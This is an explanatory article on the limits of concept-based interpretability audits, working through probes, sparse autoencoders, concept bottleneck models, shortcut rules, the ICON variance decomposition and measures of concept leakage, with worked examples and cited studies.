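# Why auditing isolated concepts can miss how a model composes them

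## What a concept audit checks and what it is taken to prove

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new list, called its activations. A layer's activations for one input are a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, often several thousand. Nobody decides beforehand what each number stands for. Training adjusts the network to make its outputs match the labels in the data, and whatever information the activations carry is a by-product.

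One branch of interpretability research looks for concepts in a model's activations. A concept is a property a person can name, such as "striped" or "located in Texas", that an input either has or lacks. The researcher lists the concepts that ought to matter for a task, then checks the activations for each, searching for components that fill those roles. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this approach with reverse engineering, which starts from the network's components and tries to work out what each one does.

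A concept audit gives a verdict on each concept separately. Its readers usually also want to know the composition rule, which is the function the model uses to combine concepts into an answer.

### Concept detectors

A concept detector is any method for determining whether a network's internal state carries a given concept. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of a finished network. Researchers label a set of inputs for the concept, such as whether each photograph shows stripes, then run the inputs through the network and record the activations *h* at some layer. The probe learns to predict the labels from *h*. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, *w·h + b*, and outputs "present" when the sum exceeds zero. If the probe predicts accurately on inputs it wasn't trained on, the concept is readable from that layer. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe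 can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the network's output.

A concept activation vector is a direction in activation space, fitted by almost the same procedure to separate examples with a concept from examples without it. Once researchers have the direction for "striped", they can measure how much the network's score for "zebra" changes when the activations move a small step along it.

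Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a concept or labelled examples to start from. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few active features, each ideally matching one concept. Its encoder turns *h* into a much longer list *z*, and its decoder *D* turns *z* back into an approximation of *h*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard training objective as the average of ‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total size of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero. After training, a person or a language model names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and proposing what they have in common.

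A concept bottleneck model has a built-in concept detector. It first predicts named concepts, then predicts the label from those predictions, often with a weighted sum that a person can inspect. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a living room. If the model wrongly scores "bed" at 0.8 and outputs "bedroom", a user can set that score to zero and get the right label without retraining. According to the paper, the scores show "not just what the model predicted, but why".

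After detecting a concept, researchers often use ablation. They remove a concept or component from the network's internal state, for instance by setting some activations to zero, and see what changes. If the output changes, that is evidence that the network relied on something the ablation removed. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that it did not, because the network may store the same information elsewhere.

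### The audit argument

The term "concept auditing" appears in the subtitle of *ICON decomposition* (2026), which tests its method with lists of 5 to 100 candidate concepts. Drawing a conclusion about the network's rule from such an audit requires three premises.

1. A detector finds each expected concept in the network's activations.
2. The expected concepts together suffice to determine the right answer.
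3. The network gives the right answer.
4. Therefore the network derives its answer from these concepts by the expected rule.

All three premises can be true of a network that does not combine the concepts by the expected rule. Premise 1 concerns what an observer can read off the activations, premise 2 guarantees only that a correct rule exists, and premise 3 concerns outputs on the tested inputs. The conclusion is still appealing, because a network that represents the right concepts and gives the right outputs seems likely to have combined them by that rule.

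In a hypothetical example, a network has to recognise zebras, and two concepts are enough to identify them, A ("striped") and B ("horse-shaped"). The intended rule is "A and B". The training photographs show elephants, tigers and zebras, but no horses.

| Animal | A: striped | B: horse-shaped | In training? | Output of "A and B" | Output of "B alone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
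| Tiger | 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Zebra | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Horse | 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |

The rule "B alone" fits every training photograph and errs only on horses, which it labels as zebras. If the detectors for both concepts are perfect, even on horses, a network that follows "B alone" meets premises 1 and 2. It also meets premise 3 on any test set drawn from the same source as the training data, but the conclusion is still false. Such a network has found a reasoning shortcut, a solution that gives correct training labels through concepts or rules other than the intended ones.

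Ablation does better than detection in this small case. Removing "striped" from the network's state on a zebra photograph creates the combination that training left out. A network following "A and B" would then change its output, while one following "B alone" would not. The test works only if the removal takes out the stripes and leaves the rest of the state as it would be for a horse. Interchange interventions, which replace part of a network's state on one input with its state on another, extend this idea to whole rules.

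### How many rules fit

With *n* binary concepts there are 2ⁿ combinations. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules. Each combination that occurs in training fixes the rule's output for that combination only. If *m* different combinations occur, 2^(2ⁿ − *m*) rules fit the training data without error.

For the zebra network, that gives 2^(4 − 3) = 2 rules, which are the two in the table. With five concepts and 20 of the 32 combinations seen, 2¹² = 4,096 rules fit, and only one of them is the intended rule. More photographs of the same combinations do not lower the number. The textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* (artint.info) gives an example with five features and five training examples, where at least 2²⁷ rules, about 134 million, fit the data. It concludes that a learner needs a bias to make predictions on unseen cases, meaning a preference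 among rules that does not come from the data.

The count can understate the problem because it leaves out rules that use properties missing from the list, such as the background of the photograph. It can also overstate the problem because it treats all fitting rules as equally likely, when most of the 4,096 are irregular rules that ordinary networks would not tend to learn. The audit argument is logically invalid, but its conclusion would usually be right if networks reliably learned the rule people have in mind. Its reliability therefore depends on which rules networks learn in practice.

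Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, tested this by training models on three of the four combinations of two features. In one experiment, a small text network classified film reviews by sentiment. The second feature, irrelevant to the label, was whether the review contained the word "film". The network scored 30.1% on the missing combination, well below chance. When the researchers also removed the training reviews that contained "film", so that the network had never seen the word, the score rose to 84%. A sentiment-only rule would have classified the removed reviews correctly, but the network trained on them had also used "film" in its decision.

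The missing combination caused this deficit, not the correlation between the word and the label. Dasgupta and colleagues tested the correlation explanation on photographs of faces. They kept the correlation between the irrelevant feature and the label at the same strength, 0.58, but included all four combinations, and the deficit disappeared.

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports the opposite preference, using the same three-of-four design and synthetic data, in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. These models extended what they had learned in training to the fourth combination by the single relevant feature, as a person would. The preference therefore varies with the learner and the data, and an audit of the concepts alone does not reveal it.

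Cleaner concepts do not remove the problem either. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) studied kernel models given inputs in which the concepts were already perfectly separate. These statistical models approximate neural networks under certain conditions and are simple enough for proofs. For two concepts with values *a* and *b*, the output on a pair seen in training has the form f₁(*a*) + f₂(*b*) + f₁₂(*a*, *b*), where the last term can memorise the label of that pair. On an unseen pair, the last term is missing, leaving f₁(*a*) + f₂(*b*).

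In the zebra case, suppose the model does no memorising, so the pair terms are zero. Its outputs must then satisfy f(0,1) = f(0,0) + f(1,1) − f(1,0). A model that reproduces the training values exactly gives the horse 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, the output for a zebra. Memorising shifts this figure by an amount that depends on the model. Lippl and Stachenfeld also found the failures their theory predicts in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers.

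An audit can score combinations separately, as *A framework for auditing grounding claims* (2025) does. One of its test cases is a program that moves about a 10 × 10 plane on commands such as "blue east", where the colour names a landmark, the direction names a step, and the declared composition rule is to add the two. The largest error was 0.098 on the six single words and 0.580 on the eight two-word commands, two of which were left out of training. Adding two single-word errors could produce an error of at most 0.196, so most of the 0.580 came from how the program combined the words.

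### Four relations between concepts and answers

Research on composition deals with several relations, and the audit argument can break at a different premise in each.

The first is part to whole, as when a bird belongs to a certain species because it has that species' beak, wing and tail. In a concept bottleneck model, anyone can inspect the step from parts to species, but the model can still misread the parts. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, tested one such model on computer-drawn birds. There were 50 classes, each a unique combination of five parts. They held out ten classes at a time but kept every variant of every part in the training set. On familiar classes, the model read the parts with an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.99. On held-out classes, its accuracy for tails fell to 0.26. The table from parts to classes was correct by construction, yet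 when the predicted parts matched exactly one class, that class was wrong 93% of the time. In one image, the bird differed from a familiar class only in its wing, and the model predicted the wing that had appeared with that beak in training. Premise 1 therefore held only for familiar combinations. Another weakness of these models is concept leakage, which is information in a concept's predicted score beyond the concept's true value.

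Premise 2 fails when the answer depends on which property belongs to which object. A street scene with a red car and a green traffic light contains "red" and "traffic light", and so does a scene with a green car and a red traffic light. Detectors for the two concepts give the same readings on both scenes, but a driver must stop only in the second. A list of the concepts present therefore does not determine whether the driver must stop. The network also needs binding, which means representing which color belongs to which object.

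An audit of isolated concepts can also miss how an intermediate step relates to a conclusion. A language model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas should go from Dallas to Texas to Austin. A probe may find "Texas" in the activations even though the answer comes from a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

The last relation is the logical rule, such as "striped and horse-shaped". Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were properly nested. A string is properly nested if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones at any point. Every training string met both conditions or neither, so checking for equal counts was enough to classify them. All the models reached at least 99%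 accuracy on new strings of the same kind, but they disagreed on strings with equal counts in the wrong order. One group rejected nearly all of these strings, another accepted nearly all, and a small third group went by the first symbol. Among models with two or three layers, the rule a model learned depended partly on the random seed.

The same study found that a model's internals can help predict which rule it will apply to unfamiliar strings, which is a serious reply to scepticism about inspecting them. Using only strings like those in training, Li and colleagues examined attention heads, the components that control how much each position in a string draws on the others. In some models they found heads that tracked the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones, and those models usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings. The researchers could establish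 this link because they had many models whose behaviour on those strings they could check, which someone auditing a single network does not have. When they ablated the heads, they also found that some suppressed the nesting rule, even though the presence of these heads predicted its use.

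## Encoded versus used: what detecting a concept shows

A concept in a network can be encoded, used, or used as intended, and these are easy to confuse. It is encoded if an observer can read it off the activations. It is used if changing it alone would change the output. It is used as intended if the output depends on it through the expected composition rule. A network that identifies zebras by horse shape alone may encode "striped" without using it. A network that answers "zebra" for any animal that is striped or horse-shaped uses both concepts, but not as intended, so it would mistake tigers for zebras.

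A probe tests only whether a network encodes a concept, so its accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the concept. People often infer use anyway, because training rewards a network only for its outputs, and information that survives to a late layer seems likely to affect those outputs. *Representation Is Not Reliance*, an ICML paper, tested this inference in image classifiers. The researchers trained one model on images in which an irrelevant visual cue predicted the label, and used automated concept discovery to find the image patterns that carried the cue. They then looked for the same patterns in a model trained without that bias. The patterns were separable in the second model's activations, so a detector would have found them in both models, though only the first had learned to use the cue to predict the label.

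Failing to find a concept with a probe also doesn't show that the network ignores it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) summarises earlier work in which information affected a network's output before a linear probe could easily read it.

### How correlations produce false detections

A network can encode a concept without using it, simply because its layers have not yet discarded that part of the input. A probe can also succeed when a layer encodes nothing specific to the concept, if the concept is correlated with something the layer does encode.

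Suppose half the photographs in an audit show zebras, and grass appears in 90% of the zebra photographs and 10% of the others. The network's last layer holds a single number, 1 for "zebra" and 0 otherwise, which it computes correctly without using the grass. A probe for grass can output "grass" whenever that number is 1 and be right 90% of the time. The correlation between grass and zebras is 0.8, so the number explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance in grass. The probe's score depends as much on the audit photographs as on the network, because the same probe would do no better than chance if grass were equally common in photographs with and without zebras.

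Correlations between concepts have the same effect. If a medical model relies on a patient's sex, a probe may also find income or body mass index, because these correlate with sex. *ICON decomposition* cites a similar case with concept activation vectors. In a collection of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties occurred together almost only in pictures of men, and the vectors for the two concepts pointed in nearly the same direction. Steering an image generator towards "necktie" also added facial hair.

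In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how strong a correlation between concepts must be to cause problems for concept detectors. They generated sentences with four known properties (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and controlled the correlation between two of them, for instance by making most sentences about science positive in tone. They then trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on two language models' activations for these sentences, and measured how closely each detector's best feature followed the true concept.

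Probes did best, and their scores stayed fairly steady up to a correlation of about 0.5. Beyond that, most methods got worse, including the probes, which were trained on correct labels. One variant, the sparse shift autoencoder, maintained its performance until the two concepts always occurred together. In principle, a few sentences that contain only one of the concepts are enough to separate them, but most detectors needed more.

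### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

One remedy is to score all the concepts together. *ICON decomposition* does this by measuring how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the correct label. The researcher records the activations *H* for a few hundred inputs, puts the candidate concepts into a table *C* with the label as an extra column, and rescales every column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

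1. Find a weighted sum of activations, *Hu*, and a weighted sum of concepts, *Cv*, with the largest possible covariance. Both lists of weights must have length 1. Statisticians call this partial least squares.
2. Subtract what each sum explains from its own table and repeat the search on what is left. Stop when a new pair would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
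3. For each pair, calculate the share of the layer's variance that runs along *Hu* and that the concepts can predict.
4. Divide that share among the concepts. The concept with the largest weight in *v* goes first and receives everything it can explain alone. Each later concept receives only what it adds.
5. Add up each concept's credit over all pairs. These totals and the unexplained remainder sum to 1.

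In the grass example, the label "zebra" explains all the variance of the single number, so it goes first and receives a share of 1. Grass alone could explain 64% but explains nothing beyond what the label does, so it receives 0.

Step 4 is a convention, because the data don't determine which of two correlated concepts should be credited with the variance they share. For example, a network's output might be 0.55A + 0.45B, where A and B each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. If these are the only two concepts in the table, A goes first and is credited with about 92% of the variance, which leaves 8% for B, although the network weights the two almost equally. The convention prevents many false detections but can understate how much the network uses a concept.

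The researchers first tested ICON on simulated images, for which they could calculate each concept's true importance. They varied a concept in the simulator and measured how much of each layer's variance this caused. Of 100 candidate concepts, 85 did not influence the images, and 60 of those 85 were correlated with concepts that did. The researchers trained 90 networks, covering six causal set-ups, five sets of layer widths and three random seeds. Each method received 500 images and 30 of the concepts. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between true and estimated shares, so 0 meant exact recovery and 1 meant complete disagreement.

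At the last hidden layer, ICON's error was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. One layer earlier, the errors were 0.34 and 0.52. At the output, a classical statistic did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.15. As the correlation between irrelevant and influential concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance a linear probe assigned to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance ICON assigned to them hardly changed.

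The simulation also shows that a network can encode much that it does not use. Thirteen of the concepts shaped the images but did not affect the label. These concepts made up 72 to 84% of the total true importance two layers before the output, but 1 to 2% at the output.

### A microscope, a brain scan and a shortcut

The skin-cancer experiment in *ICON decomposition* comes closer to a real audit. The researchers pasted a microscope-lens artifact into some photographs of melanoma and trained ten image classifiers, varying the share of melanoma images with the artifact from 0 to 90%. The more often the artifact appeared, the more the classifiers relied on it. At the highest rate, accuracy was 7 percentage points higher on test images with the artifact than on clean ones. The artifact's importance at the output, as measured by ICON, rose from about 0 to 43%.

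To test for false detections, the researchers audited a classifier that had never seen the artifact. They used nine sets of images, in which the correlation between the artifact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The classifier couldn't have learned to use the artifact, yet a linear probe assigned the artifact up to 12% of the total importance. ICON assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers. In early layers, ICON found the artifact both in this classifier and in one trained to exploit it, because the artifact was visible in the images. The first classifier then filtered it out, while the second carried it through to the output. Tracking a concept across layers therefore gives better evidence of use than a score at any single layer.

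These percentages divide only the variance that the listed concepts explain. In the hidden layers of the two skin-cancer networks that the paper compares in detail, the list left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained. Some of the remainder may come from concepts missing from the list, and some from listed concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly, but ICON cannot fully detect nonlinear encoding and doesn't separate the two sources.

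The researchers also used ICON on a case where nobody knew the answer. They trained a network to identify binge drinkers from brain scans of middle-aged and older people. Its accuracy was 60%, where chance was 50%. According to ICON, sex explained the largest share of the variance at the output, and binge drinking explained almost nothing more once sex was accounted for. A probe also ranked sex highly, but alongside binge drinking and several health measures, so it was unclear from the probe whether the network had found a real sign of drinking in the brain. When the researchers trained a new network on a sample in which sex no longer correlated with drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%, a loss of about two thirds of the advantage over chance.

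In a second brain-scan model, which predicted age, the probe ranked employment status second, after age itself. Older people are more often retired, so this could be the grass problem again. ICON gave employment almost no importance, and a separate statistical test found no significant link between employment and the prediction after controlling for age and the other leading concepts.

The method in *Hide and Seek* (2026) passed a similar test of reliance. The study planted a shortcut at eleven rates, from 0 to 100%, and measured how strongly a classifier favored it over the real concepts. As the classifier favored the shortcut more, the method gave less importance to the real concepts, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two image collections. Such evidence can support the claim that a network uses a concept, but *ICON decomposition* recommends following its scores with targeted tests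 because the scores come from observation alone.

### From reading a concept to changing it

Mueller and colleagues ran such a test by intervening on the networks directly. By the usual measures, their sparse autoencoders had separated the four properties of the sentences well. Most features responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features. A probe needed at least ten features before adding more made little difference.

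The researchers then steered one feature at a time, setting it to five times its highest value in the training data and measuring the effect on each concept with probes on the model's last layer. Earlier work had found that the features that detect a concept in the input differ from those that control it in the output, so the researchers chose each feature by its estimated effect on the later layer. Steering raised the intended concept but also shifted others. The study's selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the summed effects on unrelated ones. It averaged between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of twelve settings. A score of 0.3 means the side effects together were more than three times as large as the intended effect.

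A feature can therefore respond to a single concept and still affect several when a researcher manipulates it. This weakens the inference from "encoded" to "used", because the output may change because of a side effect of steering. It also limits what ablation can show about the parts of a larger concept. The side effects were at least predictable, since steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

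### Why a single layer may be misleading

Some interpretability researchers think these failures reflect a more general problem. A detector fitted to one layer finds regularities in that layer's activations, but an auditor wants to know which quantities the later layers use. The two can differ even when the detector works perfectly.

Activations inherit patterns from the data. If every input to a network is a pair of numbers lying on some curve, the curve will show up in the activations, even if the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. Activations also contain by-products of computation. Suppose ten neurons together approximate *x*², and the next layer uses only the one weighted sum that gives *x*². The neurons' activations also vary in other directions, and their layer alone doesn't show which direction the next layer uses.

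In the example most relevant to composition, a network is given red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder could describe each input with two active features, such as "red" and "square", or with one of four combined features, such as "red square". Its training objective favours the combined features because they are sparser, with only one active at a time. An auditor would then find "red square" as a single concept and miss that the network uses its colour and shape separately.

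Critics of this argument point out that researchers can intervene on a feature and see whether the output changes. This test rules out features with no effect, but a direction close to the one the network uses will also change the output. It can also be hard to know in advance what the right change would be.

Another reply is that the two descriptions of the coloured shapes are equivalent. Adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later layers gives the effect of "red", and an auditor who knows which concepts are present has learned a great deal. The defenders answer that the raw activations are also a complete description, so a breakdown can't be trusted just because it is complete, and that the whole task is to find the breakdown that fits the network's later computation.

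The critics have the stronger argument if the goal is to list a model's concepts, but not if the goal is to find the rule for composing them, because the descriptions are equivalent only on the combinations the auditor has examined. If blue circles never appeared in training, a network that reads colour and shape separately could still handle one, while a network that learned each combination as a unit might fail. The defenders propose fitting detectors with information from later layers or from the network's weights. But they don't claim to have shown that studying activations is hopeless, and some critics add that weights mean little until someone knows what kinds of input they act on.

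### What cleaner neurons would settle

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because neurons, the individual units of a layer, seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread such cases and that people can understand most neurons directly. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

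Other findings support this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described briefly. In the one model they tested for sparsity, prediction error rose by 2.9% when they kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the parts of the network chosen for each word. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic sampled what neurons add to a language model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

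The question is still open. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 models and found that larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per word as the smallest. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

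If the neuron findings hold up, they resolve part of the objection to single-layer detectors. A neuron is part of the network, and it adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to later layers. An auditor who can interpret the neuron doesn't need to wonder whether the feature is an artifact of a second model. Clean neurons would also make it easier to trace which units feed into which, which would help in working out a composition rule.

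Reading the neurons is only a start, because knowing which concepts they represent doesn't show how the model combines them. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the word "John" both when a language model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's contribution is clear in both cases, but it doesn't show how the model got from the question to the name. They also found that a researcher usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

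### Why importance scores leave the rule open

One way to test a combination of concepts is to recompute the network's output from it. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) does this for methods that explain an image classifier with a few discovered concepts and an importance score for each. For every class, its measure multiplies each concept's strength in the image by its importance, sums the products, and compares the total with the network's own score. Kumar and Ahuja chose this over the common method of deleting concepts because a deletion can be incomplete or leave the network in a state no real image would produce.

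They tested their measure on explanations of known quality. They started with one that was perfect because it used the classifier's own final weights, then randomized its importance scores, and then its concepts too. Their measure's results got worse, as expected. An earlier measure still gave a perfect result with random importance scores because it never used them. Another gave a better result for a completely random explanation than for the perfect one.

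Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven explanation methods on photographs of objects, with most methods using five concepts per class. The sparse autoencoder's explanation came closest to the network. It picked the same top class 99.2% of the time but assigned about 20% of the probability to different classes. Another method picked the same top class 98.9% of the time but misplaced 63% of the probability. An explanation can therefore agree with the network's answer and still weigh the alternatives very differently. The measure works only at the last layer, where the network takes a weighted sum. In earlier layers the combination may not be a sum, and then even correct importance scores don't determine how the concepts combine.

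If two concepts, A and B, are independent and each is present half the time, their four combinations are equally common. A network that computes "A and B" then outputs 1 in a quarter of cases, always with A present. The covariance between A and the output is 1/4 − (1/2 × 1/4) = 1/8. The standard deviations are 1/2 for A and √3/4 for the output, so the correlation is (1/8) ÷ (√3/8) = 1/√3, or about 0.58. By symmetry, B has the same correlation with the output. The same calculation for "A or B" also gives 0.58.

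| Rule | Output when neither, only B, only A, or both are present | Correlation with A, and with B | Cases in which switching A changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.58 | 50% |
| A or B | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.58 | 50% |
| Exactly one of A and B | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Both or neither | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 100% |

Networks following "A and B" and "A or B" would get identical importance scores but disagree on half of all inputs. Dividing up the variance doesn't distinguish them either, because under both rules each concept explains a third of it and the last third depends on the two together. If the auditor adds the correct label to the list of concepts, as *ICON decomposition* recommends, the analysis attributes the output of any network that is always right entirely to the label, whichever rule the network follows.

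"Exactly one of A and B" is a harder case, because neither concept correlates with the output even though the network depends completely on both. The measure of true importance in the ICON simulations would also give each concept 0, since it doesn't credit any single concept with variance from interactions. Switching a concept on or off reveals the dependence, but the last column of the table still doesn't distinguish "and" from "or".

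An auditor could tell "A and B" from "A or B" by counting outputs, since the first gives a 1 in a quarter of cases and the second in three quarters. Counting doesn't work for the last two rules in the table, because both give a 1 half the time. They also have the same scores in every column, yet they disagree on every input. To distinguish them, the auditor has to record the effect of switching A separately for each value of B.

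## Concept leakage: scores that carry more than the concept

In a concept bottleneck model, a label predictor turns concepts into a label. An auditor can feed it each combination of A and B and record the result, but this test can miss how the model behaves in normal use, when the label predictor receives predicted scores between 0 and 1, such as 0.9 or 0.7, instead of the true concepts. These scores can carry information beyond whether each concept is present. This extra information is called concept leakage.

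### Measuring the excess in bits

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information between X and Y is I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X.

Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ its predicted score and Y the label. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In concept-task leakage, the score carries more information about the label than the true concept does, so that I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y). In inter-concept leakage, the scores for two concepts share more information than the true concepts do, so that I(Ĉ₁;Ĉ₂) > I(C₁;C₂), as when the score for a bird's tail also depends on its wing. Information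 that the true concept already carries, such as what stripes indicate about zebras, is not leakage.

Suppose a model must distinguish two equally common bird species using only the concept "has wings". The uncertainty about the species Y is 1 bit. Every bird has wings, so the true concept C gives no information about the species, and I(C;Y) = 0. The model's score Ĉ for "has wings" is 0.9 for the first species and 0.7 for the second. Its concept accuracy is perfect at the usual cut-off of 0.5, but the score also identifies the species, so I(Ĉ;Y) = 1 bit. A label predictor that answers "first species" when the score is above 0.8 is always right, and its explanation is that the bird has wings. If a user confirms that the bird has wings by setting the score to 1, the model answers "first species" for every bird and its accuracy drops to 50%.

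The idea goes back to two papers from 2021, which Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) describes in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence a prediction, and found that a model can predict a concept accurately without relying only on that concept's features. Mahinpei and colleagues then showed that continuous scores let a label predictor exploit information about other concepts or about the label.

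*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mahinpei's group also found weaker leakage when models passed on only yes-or-no answers. Mistakes can cause this leakage. If a model wrongly says that one in ten birds of the first species has no wings, but never makes this mistake with the second, its answers carry about 0.05 bits of information about the species.

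### How leakage can hide a composition rule

The audit argument's second premise already excludes the wings example, because the concepts there don't determine the answer. But leakage can also occur when the concepts do determine it. Suppose the correct label is "exactly one of A and B", and all four combinations are equally common. Comparing a weighted sum of the true values with a threshold can't compute this rule, but the same method can work with leaky scores. The label predictor here adds the two scores and answers 1 if the total exceeds 1.25.

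| True concepts | Score for A | Score for B | Total | Model's output | Output if given the true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |

Every score falls on the correct side of 0.5, and every label is correct. An auditor who reads the label predictor would conclude that the model computes "A and B", because with true concept values of 0 or 1, only 1 + 1 exceeds 1.25. But the model computes "exactly one", which gives a different answer for three of the four combinations. The model does part of the composing before the bottleneck, by lowering the score for A when B is also present.

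Parisini and colleagues found evidence of this effect in trained models. They altered the tasks in three synthetic datasets so that the label depended on the concepts in ways their weighted-sum predictor couldn't capture. On the two simple-shape image datasets, the predictor's accuracy when trained on the true concepts fell from 100% to 81% and 86%. When they trained whole models on the altered tasks, leakage was higher in seven of nine comparisons. Missing concepts raised leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Leakage also grew when training put too little weight on concept accuracy, and when the scores could take a wider range of values than a yes-or-no concept needs.

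The usual accuracy figures don't show any of this. In one comparison, two models trained on computer-drawn scenes had perfect accuracy on both concepts and labels. The researchers then replaced every concept score with the concept's true value, which corrected no mistakes because every concept prediction was already right. One model still performed as well as a label predictor trained on the true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short.

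Such a drop can also have causes other than leakage. A label predictor trained on scores of 0.2 for "absent" and 0.6 for "present" might make errors when given 0 and 1, even if the original scores carried no extra information. The replacement test therefore needs to be paired with a direct measure of the information in the scores. In this comparison, the model that failed the test also had the higher leakage scores.

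### What each measure detects

Parisini and colleagues turn their definitions into scores from 0 to 1. For concept-task leakage, they take the difference I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y), divide it by H(Y), set negative values to zero and average over the concepts. For inter-concept leakage, they do the same with pairs of concepts, dividing each term by the uncertainty of the two concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the concept-task score and the accuracy lost in the replacement test ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an earlier measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The earlier measure also indicated leakage in models whose two stages were trained separately and connected only by yes-or-no concept predictions, which by the researchers' definition cannot leak.

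Makonnen and colleagues instead measure I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information that the scores add about the label once all the true concepts are known. They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together. Their estimate of leakage is how much lower the second classifier's average log loss is. In synthetic data with 30 levels of planted leakage, the estimates generally followed the true level. They also depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, although true conditional mutual information cannot be.

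For a single concept that the model always gets right, the two approaches give the same number of bits, but they differ when the model makes mistakes. A poor detector can lose some legitimate information about the label and pick up an equal amount of extra information, so the difference in Parisini's score is zero. The conditional measure would still register the extra information.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure called surplus accuracy, the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts. They tested it on photographs of clothing with ten classes and an incomplete list of eight concepts, such as "tops", which covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. The best possible predictor could reach only 60% with the true concepts, but a standard concept bottleneck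 model reached 91.19%. The surplus of about 31 points must have come from something other than the true concepts.

The measures disagree on the two worked examples.

| Measure | Wings | Exactly one of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-task leakage score | 1 | 1 |
| Inter-concept leakage score | does not apply (one concept) | 1 |
| Information added to the true concepts | 1 bit | 0 |
| Surplus accuracy | 50 points | 0 |
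| Accuracy after replacing scores with true values | falls from 100% to 50% | falls from 100% to 25% |

The two zeros follow from the definitions. If the true concepts determine the label, as the audit argument's second premise assumes, no score can add information about the label, and no model can exceed a ceiling of 100%. An auditor who relies on either measure in that setting will never find leakage, however thoroughly the rule is hidden in the scores.

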